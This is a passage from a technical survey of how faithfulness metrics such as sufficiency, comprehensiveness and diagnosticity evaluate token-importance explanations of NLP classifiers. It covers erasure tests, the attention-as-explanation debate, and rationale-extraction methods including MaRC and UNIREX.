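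Real classifiers also differ in this way. On the same dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, and normalising the scores could change which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC between models. A model that combines evidence from many words will score worse than one that depends on a single word, even if both explanations are perfect, so low scores for accurate models may not mean that their explanations are weak.

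### Comparing real explanations with random ones

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) starts with a case where two metrics disagree. It compares four explanations for the label of the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top tokens one must delete to change the label.

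To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same prediction:

diagnosticity(F) = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Since the true faithfulness of explanations is unknown, they paired explanations from scoring methods with random importance scores and assumed that the random ones were almost always less faithful. If that assumption fails for a fraction ε of the pairs, the estimated diagnosticity is off by at most ε. A metric no better than chance would have a diagnosticity of 50%.

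Chan and colleagues drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and an older convolutional network. Comprehensiveness averaged 76.7% with BERT and 75.5% with the convolutional network, and sufficiency averaged 73.6% and 75.1%. Both metrics require at most five runs of the model per text. A metric that adds tokens one at a time scored almost as well, but it required as many runs as the text had tokens, 87 on average. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

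A year later, Zhao and Aletras (2023) repeated the test in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* and got a very different result. They used the normalised forms of the two metrics, averaged over the same five rationale ratios as in ERASER. Comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349, both worse than chance.

The two studies used different scoring methods, which may account for part of the gap. Two of the six variants in Chan and colleagues' study, LIME and word omission, delete words, as the metrics do. Zhao and Aletras used only methods based on attention, gradients or changes in the network's activations. The test also assumes that real rationales do better than random ones. Basu and Chakraborty's results show that they can do worse, and the test would mark down a good metric for correctly reporting such cases.

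### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras criticized the way the standard metrics erase text. If two methods both choose "like" and "movie" as the top two tokens, their rationales get identical scores even if one method gives nearly all the importance to "like" and the other to "movie". The metrics also ignore the importance scores of all the other tokens. Their alternative, soft erasure, removes part of every token.

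A network represents each token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the standard version of BERT. To measure soft sufficiency, the tester keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's importance score and otherwise sets it to zero. If "gorgeous" has a score of 0.9 and "a" has a score of 0.1, "gorgeous" keeps about 691 of its 768 numbers and "a" keeps about 77. For soft comprehensiveness, the tester keeps each number with a probability of one minus the score, so "gorgeous" keeps about 77 numbers and "a" about 691. The tester then runs the model on the altered lists and calculates the normalised scores with the same formulas as before.

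The results below are diagnosticity averaged over five scoring methods. Evidence Inference here means abstracts, not the full articles used in ERASER.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Hard comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Hard sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 18 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
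| MultiRC | 305 | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Evidence Inference | 363 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| Average | | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure did better than hard erasure on average, but its averages of 0.529 and 0.462 are close to chance, and results varied widely between datasets. Soft comprehensiveness was well above 0.5 on AG News and Evidence Inference and below it on the other two datasets. The soft version was worse than the hard one for sufficiency on AG News and for comprehensiveness on MultiRC.

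The formulas also give perfect scores to an explanation that doesn't distinguish between any two words. If a method gives every token an importance of 1, soft sufficiency keeps the whole text and soft comprehensiveness removes all of it, so both scores are 1. This is the soft equivalent of choosing the entire text as the rationale.

One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. For a news report about an Olympic softball team, a gradient-based method gave the tokens very similar importance scores. It scored 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, compared with 0.003 and 0.315 for random importance scores. They took this as a strength of soft erasure, since a model may weight all words equally. However, the method would also score this well if its importance scores were all close to 1.

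Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified the general problem. The average importance score determines how much of the text is kept, so methods with different averages are tested with different amounts of text. To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that the average reaches a fixed target. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 lowers their average from 0.65 to 0.465 without changing their order. They repeat this for many targets and compare methods at each one. On Llama and Mistral language models, Huang and Chan's own method did well on this version of comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

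### Whether ties explain the scores below one half

Diagnosticity counts a success only when the real explanation scores strictly higher than the random one, so every tie is a failure. One metric in Chan and colleagues' study records only whether deleting the most important token changes the label, which happens for at most 14% of texts with recent scoring methods. Most pairs therefore tie, and the metric's diagnosticity with BERT was 8%.

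Clipping can create ties in the normalised scores. If deleting one rationale raises the model's confidence by 0.02 and deleting another raises it by 0.10, the raw comprehensiveness scores are −0.02 and −0.10, but both become 0 after clipping. Chan and colleagues did not clip. If a third of the pairs tied and the real explanation scored higher in 60% of the others, diagnosticity would be 0.40, close to the 0.394 that Zhao and Aletras found.

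But ties on that scale seem unlikely in Zhao and Aletras's experiment. They averaged over five rationale lengths, so two different rationales would normally tie only if clipping affected both of them at every length. This could happen when the model predicts its default label, but probably not for a third of all texts. Clipping also can't be the whole explanation, because results varied with the scoring method under identical clipping. On SST, hard comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.535 with integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank input and the real one, and 0.349 with attention. Zhao and Aletras do not report how many pairs tied, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall clipping causes. Counting each tie as half a success would show this.

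Another possible cause is repetition. In one abstract on a blood pressure drug, one method's top 20% of tokens included the drug's name, "aliskiren", several times, along with repeated words like "from" and "in". The random rationale was more varied, and its hard comprehensiveness was slightly higher, at 0.853 against 0.813. Repeats take up some of a rationale's limited length, so it covers less of the evidence, even if the model did rely on the repeated word.

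### The effect of the rationale ratio

Zhao and Aletras also examined the hard metrics separately at each rationale length. Both scores tended to rise with the rationale ratio on all four datasets, largely because a longer rationale keeps more text in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test.

Diagnosticity, by contrast, rose at first and then fell on the short texts of SST and AG News. Nine random tokens from an 18-token sentence will often include the word that decides the label, so the real explanation can do little better.

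The longer texts behaved differently. On Evidence Inference, comprehensiveness changed less with rationale length. Zhao and Aletras suggest that removing 2% of a 300-token abstract, or six tokens, may already take out everything relevant to the task, so further removals make little difference. On MultiRC, both scores were higher at a ratio of 30% than at 20%, but diagnosticity was lower. Choosing between these ratios by faithfulness score would therefore have favored the one at which the score was less trustworthy.

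They concluded that researchers should evaluate the importance scores of all tokens and treat the length of the displayed rationale as a practical matter. That makes sense for choosing a scoring method, but a user who sees only ten words needs to know whether those ten are faithful, and soft erasure does not test them separately.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

Nearly all these metrics require the model to read text with parts erased. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) recounts an objection from Hooker and colleagues that performance may then fall either because the model has lost information it needed or because the input is unlike any it has seen. The result can also depend on what replaces the erased part. *Back to the Baseline* describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six scoring methods changed with the replacement.

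Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester uses a scoring method to rank the features in every training and test example, then removes the same share of top-ranked features from each. The tester then trains a new model on the reduced training set and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. Because the new model has seen only reduced examples, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried information that the rest could not replace.

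ROAR tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose a method correctly shows that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". With that word gone, a new classifier could learn from "Host" or from religious vocabulary and be nearly as accurate. The correct explanation would then get a poor ROAR result. ROAR also requires a new model for every scoring method and every share of words removed, and it produces a result for a whole dataset, not for a single rationale. ROAR and erasure scores can conflict, as they did on a set of court cases.

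Carton and colleagues tried the reverse, training a model on only the words that people had marked. This model was more accurate on rationale-only texts than a model trained on full texts in four of six datasets, with a significant gain on e-SNLI. Part of the poor sufficiency on e-SNLI may therefore come from the unfamiliar format. But the retrained model could also have used the length of the rationale as a clue to the label, since people marked close to 40% of the tokens when one sentence followed from the other and only 16% when the label was neutral.

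Developers can also train the original model to handle erased text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts the effect of altering the input, to within a stated tolerance, for the kinds of alterations used in the model's training. By this standard, masking words is a valid test only if the model was trained on masked contexts. BERT partly qualifies because it was pretrained to fill in masked words, but only about 15% of the words were hidden, whereas a sufficiency test at a 1% ratio hides 99%. A classifier already in use would usually need more training to meet the standard, and that could change what it relies on.

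### Improving the scores without improving the explanations

Erased text is unfamiliar to models, which also makes it possible to cheat on these metrics. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test texts. Their method works because full texts, rationales and texts without their rationales tend to look different from one another.

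A simplified example is a classifier that can detect whether its input is a full text, a rationale alone, or a text with the rationale removed. It labels full texts as usual, makes the same prediction with the same confidence from the rationale alone, and gives that label almost no probability when the rationale is removed. If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, raw sufficiency is a perfect 0 and comprehensiveness is 0.90. However, the decisions and highlighted words have not changed on any text that a user would submit.

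EVAL-X is a test in which a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the rationale. Its designers wanted to catch selectors that encode the label in their choice of words, but Hsia and colleagues also showed that a simple method of encoding could still raise the scores as far as they liked. Training a model on masked text therefore solves the problem of unfamiliar input but does not prevent label encoding.

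*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a valid score can stop being valid once developers build systems mainly to maximise it, because the new systems may not resemble those on which researchers first checked the score. This can happen without anyone cheating deliberately.

### New domains and random baselines

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested what happens when the full text is unfamiliar too. They trained BERT on one set of reviews and also applied it, without retraining, to two others. For example, they applied a model trained on Yelp business reviews to the film reviews in SST and IMDB. They repeated this for six datasets and used the normalised scores, for which higher is better.

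Faithfulness scores often rose in a new domain, both for explanations and for random tokens, although the researchers had expected explanations to become less faithful. These are some of the results for the model trained on Yelp. Scaled attention multiplies each attention score by its gradient, and DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a blank input.

| Test data | Accuracy of labels (F1) | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Sufficiency: random | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: random |
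|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

DeepLift's lead over random tokens in comprehensiveness is 0.04 on all three datasets, although its raw score is better outside Yelp. Scaled attention's sufficiency rises from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but its lead over random tokens falls from 0.09 to 0.04. On raw scores alone, the explanations look most sufficient on the dataset where the model is least accurate.

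Random tokens sometimes scored higher than the methods being tested. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was applied to reviews of pantry products, random tokens had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for attention and 0.25 for DeepLift. Scaled attention was the exception. It scored 0.51 here and beat random tokens in every test. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method in a new domain only if it scores above random, and they treat a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. Scoring above random is a sensible minimum, but the limits that Edin and colleagues describe also affect the size of the lead, which makes it hard to compare across models or datasets. Edin and colleagues list this study among the eleven whose comparisons may mislead.

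### Comparing explanations of different sizes

A similar problem arises when the units of explanation differ. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans, where each pair links the two parts of an input, such as a claim and its evidence. Removing only the top-ranked item of each kind would remove one token, two tokens or perhaps a dozen, which gives the span explanation an unfair advantage in both tests.

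Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the top span pairs for each text. They then add items to each of the other explanations, best first, until it contains the same number of tokens. If the two best span pairs contain 11 distinct tokens, for example, the single-token explanation gets its 11 best tokens. A random baseline uses the average number. They check whether the label changes instead of measuring probabilities.

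Sun and colleagues ran 12 comparisons, using two datasets, two models and three ways of calculating importance. At equal size, single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons and token pairs in the other five. Span pairs were never best, which they attribute to the extra words that keep a phrase readable but do not affect the prediction. But span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons, and single tokens in three.

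They credit the spans' success to their coherent meaning. But a phrase may also resemble the training texts more than scattered words do, in which case the model would lose less confidence for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Using equal token counts does not remove that advantage. On FEVER, which has the longer texts, both kinds of pairs struggled to beat the random baseline on sufficiency.

### Choosing a metric for a particular use

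Some metrics would still disagree even with better measurement. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Their proof uses an artificial model with four features. The model gives its label a probability of 1.00 when all four are present, 0.35 with only features 2 and 3, 0.30 with only 3 and 4, 0.25 with only 1 and 4, and 0.05 with only 1 and 2.

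They compare three explanations on raw sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance score an explanation gives a feature and the actual change when that feature alone is removed. Lower infidelity is better, as with raw sufficiency.

| Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
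| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation is the best on one metric. Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency because they preserve the prediction better than features 3 and 4 (0.35 against 0.30). But removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output to 0.05, while removing 2 and 3 lowers it only to 0.25. The explanation with perfect infidelity is the worst on the other two metrics, because removing features one at a time does not show how they work together. The model's output is known exactly for every combination of features, so there is no measurement error.

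Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of highlighted words does not specify whether those words are enough for the prediction or necessary for it. Whoever chooses a metric has to decide which claim to test, which altered inputs to use and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose and any rules governing it should justify those decisions, and that a metric's success on general benchmarks cannot.

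Their main case is the notice that tells rejected loan applicants why they were turned down. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries.

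That is a defensible account of how much each factor contributed, but these notices are also meant to help people find errors in their records. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, correcting it would lower the risk score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor the notice lists, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

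## Erasure experiments on methods that score tokens

Most researchers use erasure tests such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness to compare token-scoring methods, and no method has performed best across tasks. Some researchers therefore choose a method for each text, while others build the erasure test into the method.

### How the main methods calculate a score

A forward pass runs the classifier once from text to label. A backward pass starts from the output and calculates gradients. The number of passes largely determines how much computation a method needs. In the table, p is the probability of the predicted label, a is a token's attention weight, x is the list of numbers representing the token, and b is the list for a blank token.

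| Method | Score for one token | Passes per text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | a | 1 forward |
| Scaled attention | a × gradient of p with respect to a | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Input times gradient | x × gradient of p with respect to x | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | (x − b) × average gradient on the way from b to x | 1 forward and 1 backward per step, often 50 steps |
| DeepLift | the token's share of the change in activations between a blank text and the real one | 2 forward, 1 backward |
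| LIME | the token's weight in a simple sum fitted to the classifier's outputs | 1 forward for each altered copy of the text |

Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight does not show whether a word supports the predicted label or counts against it. Multiplying each weight by its gradient adds that information. If the predicted label is "positive" and more weight on "dull" would lower the probability of "positive", the score for "dull" is negative.

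Input times gradient can miss a word that matters a great deal. Suppose a single number represents "gorgeous", with 0 for blank and 1 for its real value. The output rises from 0 to 1 as this number goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At the real value the gradient is 0, so the word scores 0 although it accounts for the entire output. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging over the whole path:

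score = (x − b) × ∫ gradient of F at b + t(x − b) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here F is the classifier's output. The gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1 and the word scores 1. The scores of all tokens add up to F(text) − F(blank), a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 20 to 1,000 steps for networks like BERT and lists four ways to define "blank": zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the average of all token representations.

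DeepLift passes differences in activation back through the network, which works even where the gradient is zero.

The name of a scoring method does not fully specify how it scores tokens. A gradient method produces a score for each of the hundreds of numbers that represent a token, and these scores must then be combined. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compares two ways of combining them, using integrated gradients on film reviews. Summing the scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.528. Summing their absolute values gave 0.274, probably because words that counted against the label then ranked as high as words that supported it. LIME differed from the better version of integrated gradients by only 0.032.

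*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises the more basic objection that gradients describe the response to a tiny change, whereas an erasure test removes whole words.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights require no extra computation, and by 2019 many researchers were displaying them as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace mainly tested LSTMs that read the text in both directions before the attention layer weights the words.

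For the first condition, they compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients, which means the rankings agreed on roughly 68% of pairs, and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, τ with gradients was only about 0.1.

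To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste". They found other weights that stressed "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

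A likely reason for these results is that an LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them, so a high weight on "was" reveals little about the word itself. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the rank correlation (τ) between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. This test is lenient because attention only has to identify the representations that matter to the final layer, not the original words that matter. In networks that weighted whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset,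 neither erasure changed the label.

They then erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by gradients, and with ranking by attention multiplied by its gradient. This last method is the origin of scaled attention. Attention beat the random order, but gradients did better than attention. In every network that mixed context, the texts where gradients needed fewer erasures than attention outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

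Networks with LSTM-like layers often kept the same label until a large share of the attention weights had been erased. Networks that mixed information only between neighbouring words changed their label sooner, and those with no mixing changed it sooner still. Without mixing, attention was about as good as gradients, or better, at showing which words mattered. So when attention is a poor guide, it is largely because the network mixes information between words before weighting them.

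Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but objected to their altered attention weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but no model produced the weights that Jain and Wallace inserted afterwards, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

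They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. The F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. They concluded that such datasets cannot settle whether attention explains predictions, because it does not explain a prediction that does not need it. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also reports that equal weights made little difference in text classification. In their own tests, F1 fell more on hospital records of about 2,000 tokens, by 0.069 for diabetes and 0.039 for types of anaemia. Attention may matter more when a classifier has to find a few relevant words in a long text, though these were also different tasks.

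Next, they trained a simple network that saw each word without its neighbours, and compared different ways of weighting the words. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the LSTM's attention weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. They also trained whole models to match the LSTM's predictions while using very different attention weights. With weights from these models, the simple network scored only 0.700 on film reviews, but on the anaemia records it did as well as with the LSTM's weights.

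The diagnostic is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. But it shows that the highlighted words are useful to a second network, not that the LSTM relied on them. Serrano and Smith's erasures are closer to a test of faithfulness, and in them attention was a noisy guide to which words mattered, usually worse than gradients. The same concern applies to BERT because it mixes context in every layer, although none of these three experiments tested BERT.

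### From scores to a rationale

Suppose a classifier labels "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb" as positive, and a method gives "superb" a score of 0.40, "thin" 0.20, "truly" 0.10 and every other word less. The sentence has ten words, so a rationale limited to 20% of them can contain two. The top two tokens are "superb" and "thin", while the best two-word span is "truly superb", with a total score of 0.50. The span is easier to read but omits "thin", which scores twice as high as "truly".

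In the datasets that Chrysostomou and Aletras used for instance-specific selection, SST sentences average 18 words, so a 20% ceiling allows three whole words. MultiRC texts average 305 words, so the same ceiling allows 61 words, or about three sentences. In very short texts, the limit can cut a phrase in half. For "It's just incredibly dull", the rationale from attention at 20% was "incredibly", while instance-specific selection with a 40% ceiling returned "incredibly dull".

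### Choosing the method, length and type for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras started from the observation that the best scoring method varies. LIME gave more comprehensive rationales than scaled attention on MultiRC, for example, but less comprehensive ones on SST. Their full procedure for one text has five steps:

1. Score the tokens with each of the six methods in the table above.
2. For each method, form candidate rationales of every length up to the ceiling, both as top tokens and as the best contiguous span.
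3. Mask one candidate at a time and run the classifier on what is left.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the output on the full text.
5. Keep the candidate that moved it furthest.

For step 4 they mainly used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities of all labels before masking (P) and after it (Q):

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

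KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over labels of P × log(P / M). Suppose the classifier gives the full text probabilities of 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. Masking LIME's candidate changes them to 0.60 and 0.40, and masking DeepLift's changes them to 0.30 and 0.70. With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergences are 0.10 and 0.26, so the procedure keeps DeepLift's candidate.

Trying every length is slow on long texts, so they tested lengths in steps of 2% of the text. On MultiRC, this reduced the number of lengths from 61 to ten and the average time per text from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds. On Evidence Inference, where abstracts average 363 words and the ceiling was 10%, it reduced the number of lengths from 36 to five and the time from 1.99 to 0.26 seconds. They describe the saving on these two datasets as sevenfold, and comprehensiveness fell by only 0.01 on each when they selected top tokens.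 The larger steps saved no time on SST and AG News, since 2% of an 18-word or 36-word text is less than one word.

The experiments used BERT for SST and AG News and related networks for the other two datasets. Each cell in the table below gives normalised comprehensiveness, then normalised sufficiency, and higher is better for both. The first two columns of results are for rationales made of the top-scoring tokens, with the rationale length fixed.

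| Dataset | Average words | Ceiling | Best single method | Method chosen per text | Method, length and type chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 18 | 20% | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| AG News | 36 | 20% | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.39 |
| MultiRC | 305 | 20% | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.06 |
| Evidence Inference | 363 | 10% | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 0.49 |

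Choosing the method for each text gave significantly higher comprehensiveness than any of the six single methods on all four datasets, and significantly higher sufficiency in 18 of the 24 comparisons. However, the best single method had the highest sufficiency on every dataset except AG News. On MultiRC, no setting had a sufficiency above 0.12, so even the best rationales preserved little of the prediction.

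Choosing the length made rationales shorter. Their average length fell from 20% of the text to about 15% on MultiRC, or some 15 words, and from 10% to about 7% on Evidence Inference. On SST the average fell by less than one word. The shorter rationales were usually somewhat less sufficient.

The choice between tokens and spans mattered most on Evidence Inference. With the best single method, spans had higher sufficiency than scattered tokens (0.85 against 0.43) but lower comprehensiveness (0.55 against 0.80). Spans may work so well by themselves because a 36-word span can hold a complete statement of a trial's result. Scattered tokens can cover several mentions of the result, so removing them leaves less evidence of it in the text.

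Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can miss important differences between rationales, as one Evidence Inference example shows. Asked about results after 12 months, the classifier wrongly answered that a score had increased significantly, when the abstract reported no difference at that point. The fixed-length rationale included both the improvement at 3 and 6 months and the correct 12-month result. The shorter, instance-specific rationale ended before the 12-month result, so it showed more clearly what had probably misled the classifier. Both rationales got perfect scores of 1.0 on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

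### MaRC: learning a mask for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras search among rationales that existing methods propose. Brinner and Zarrieß instead search for the rationale directly. Their method, MaRC (mask-based rationale creation), gives every word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's representation x with that of a padding token, b:

masked text = λx + (1 − λ)b

A value near 1 keeps the word, and a value near 0 replaces it with padding. The complement swaps the two, so it hides what the masked text keeps. Starting from the same value for every word, MaRC adjusts the values step by step to minimise:

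−log p(masked text) + log p(complement) + length penalty + compactness term

The first term rewards a rationale that is enough for the classifier to predict the label, and the second rewards one whose removal prevents that prediction. The length penalty grows with the square of the average mask value, which stops MaRC from keeping the whole text.

To encourage compact rationales, MaRC also lets each word raise or lower the mask values of its neighbours. A word's influence at distance d is its weight multiplied by exp(−d²/σ). With σ at its starting value of 2, the next word receives 61% of the weight and the one after it receives 14%. The compactness term rewards larger values of σ, which spread the influence further and produce longer spans, but MaRC can still learn a sharp boundary where the other terms favour one.

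Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier that was 96.5% accurate. They averaged raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency over 19 rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text. IOU F1 measures how well a rationale agrees with the spans people marked.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.728 | −0.015 | 0.079 |
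| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.528 | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| MaRC | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.163 |
| LIME | 0.496 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Occlusion (masks five tokens at a time) | 0.415 | 0.022 | 0.125 |

MaRC's clearest advantage was in matching human spans, although its IOU F1 of 0.163 is still low. Its faithfulness scores were close to those of much simpler methods. Leaving out the compactness term, which makes spans more readable, raised comprehensiveness slightly, to 0.535, but lowered IOU F1 to 0.091. Leaving out the complement lowered comprehensiveness to 0.304.

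MaRC needs hundreds of forward and backward passes per review, which take two to three minutes. This is too slow for many live systems but practical for studying a limited set of documents. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) applies it to court cases.

### UNIREX: training the classifier to fit the rationale

UNIREX, from Chan and colleagues, adds the erasure tests to the training of the classifier. A second module, the extractor, scores the tokens, and training minimises a weighted sum of losses:

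total loss = task loss + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × plausibility loss

The faithfulness losses use L = −log p(correct label):

comprehensiveness loss = L(full text) − L(rationale removed)

sufficiency loss = L(rationale only) − L(full text)

If the correct label has a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.60 without the rationale and 0.80 on the rationale alone, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.05 − 0.51 = −0.46 and the sufficiency loss is 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17. Training pushes both down. The comprehensiveness loss has no lower bound on its own, so a margin limits how much the classifier can gain by reducing it.

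The faithfulness losses mostly train the classifier to depend on the tokens that the extractor has chosen, rather than training the extractor to find the tokens that the classifier relies on. This is because gradients cannot pass back through the all-or-nothing choice of the top k tokens to the extractor's scores. The extractor learns from human rationales through the plausibility loss. In one version, the two modules share most of their network, so the faithfulness losses also affect the extractor indirectly.

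Once trained, the extractor needs only one pass per text. Integrated gradients with the usual 50 steps were too slow to repeat throughout training, so Chan and colleagues used three steps. These are their results on SST, with raw scores averaged over five rationale lengths:

| Classifier and source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
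|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| UNIREX, separate extractor | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| UNIREX, shared network | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |
| UNIREX, random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
| UNIREX, words that people had not marked | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |

The scores improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy on SST. On Amazon reviews, which the models had not seen in training, the ordinary classifier was 91.1% accurate, the separate extractor's classifier was 89.4% accurate, and the version with integrated gradients was only 77.9% accurate, though that version's results varied widely between training runs.

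UNIREX suits developers who are free to train a new classifier. It cannot explain the decisions of one already in use, because its training produces a different model.

### Whether these methods mark their own work

Instance-specific selection maximizes nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures. As one alternative to JSD, Chrysostomou and Aletras tried the fall in the predicted label's probability, which is raw comprehensiveness, and got almost the same results. When the procedure chooses among six methods at a fixed length, each method's own rationale is a candidate, so the chosen rationale can hardly have lower comprehensiveness than any of them. It was therefore close to guaranteed that all 24 results would be significant.

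The gain may also depend on the number of candidates. With six methods, two types and steps of 2%, an average text has about 36 candidates on SST, 60 on Evidence Inference, 84 on AG News and 120 on MultiRC. The gains in comprehensiveness over the best single method of either type were 0.03, 0.08, 0.13 and 0.22, respectively. Four datasets with different tasks and classifiers can't establish the cause, but we would expect this pattern if a larger search finds larger drops by chance. Keeping the best of an equal number of random rationales would be a useful control, but Chrysostomou and Aletras did not try it.

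Part of this objection has a good reply. The search does not change the classifier, and the drop it finds is a real property of that classifier on that text. Someone who wants the words whose removal matters most has good reason to search for them. Sufficiency was also significantly higher in 18 of 24 comparisons, although the procedure does not search for it. The best single method usually did even better, so the procedure is mainly useful for avoiding a poor choice of method on a new dataset. It remains unclear whether the drop comes from missing evidence or from the classifier reacting oddly to masked text, and a search for the largest drop will favour both.

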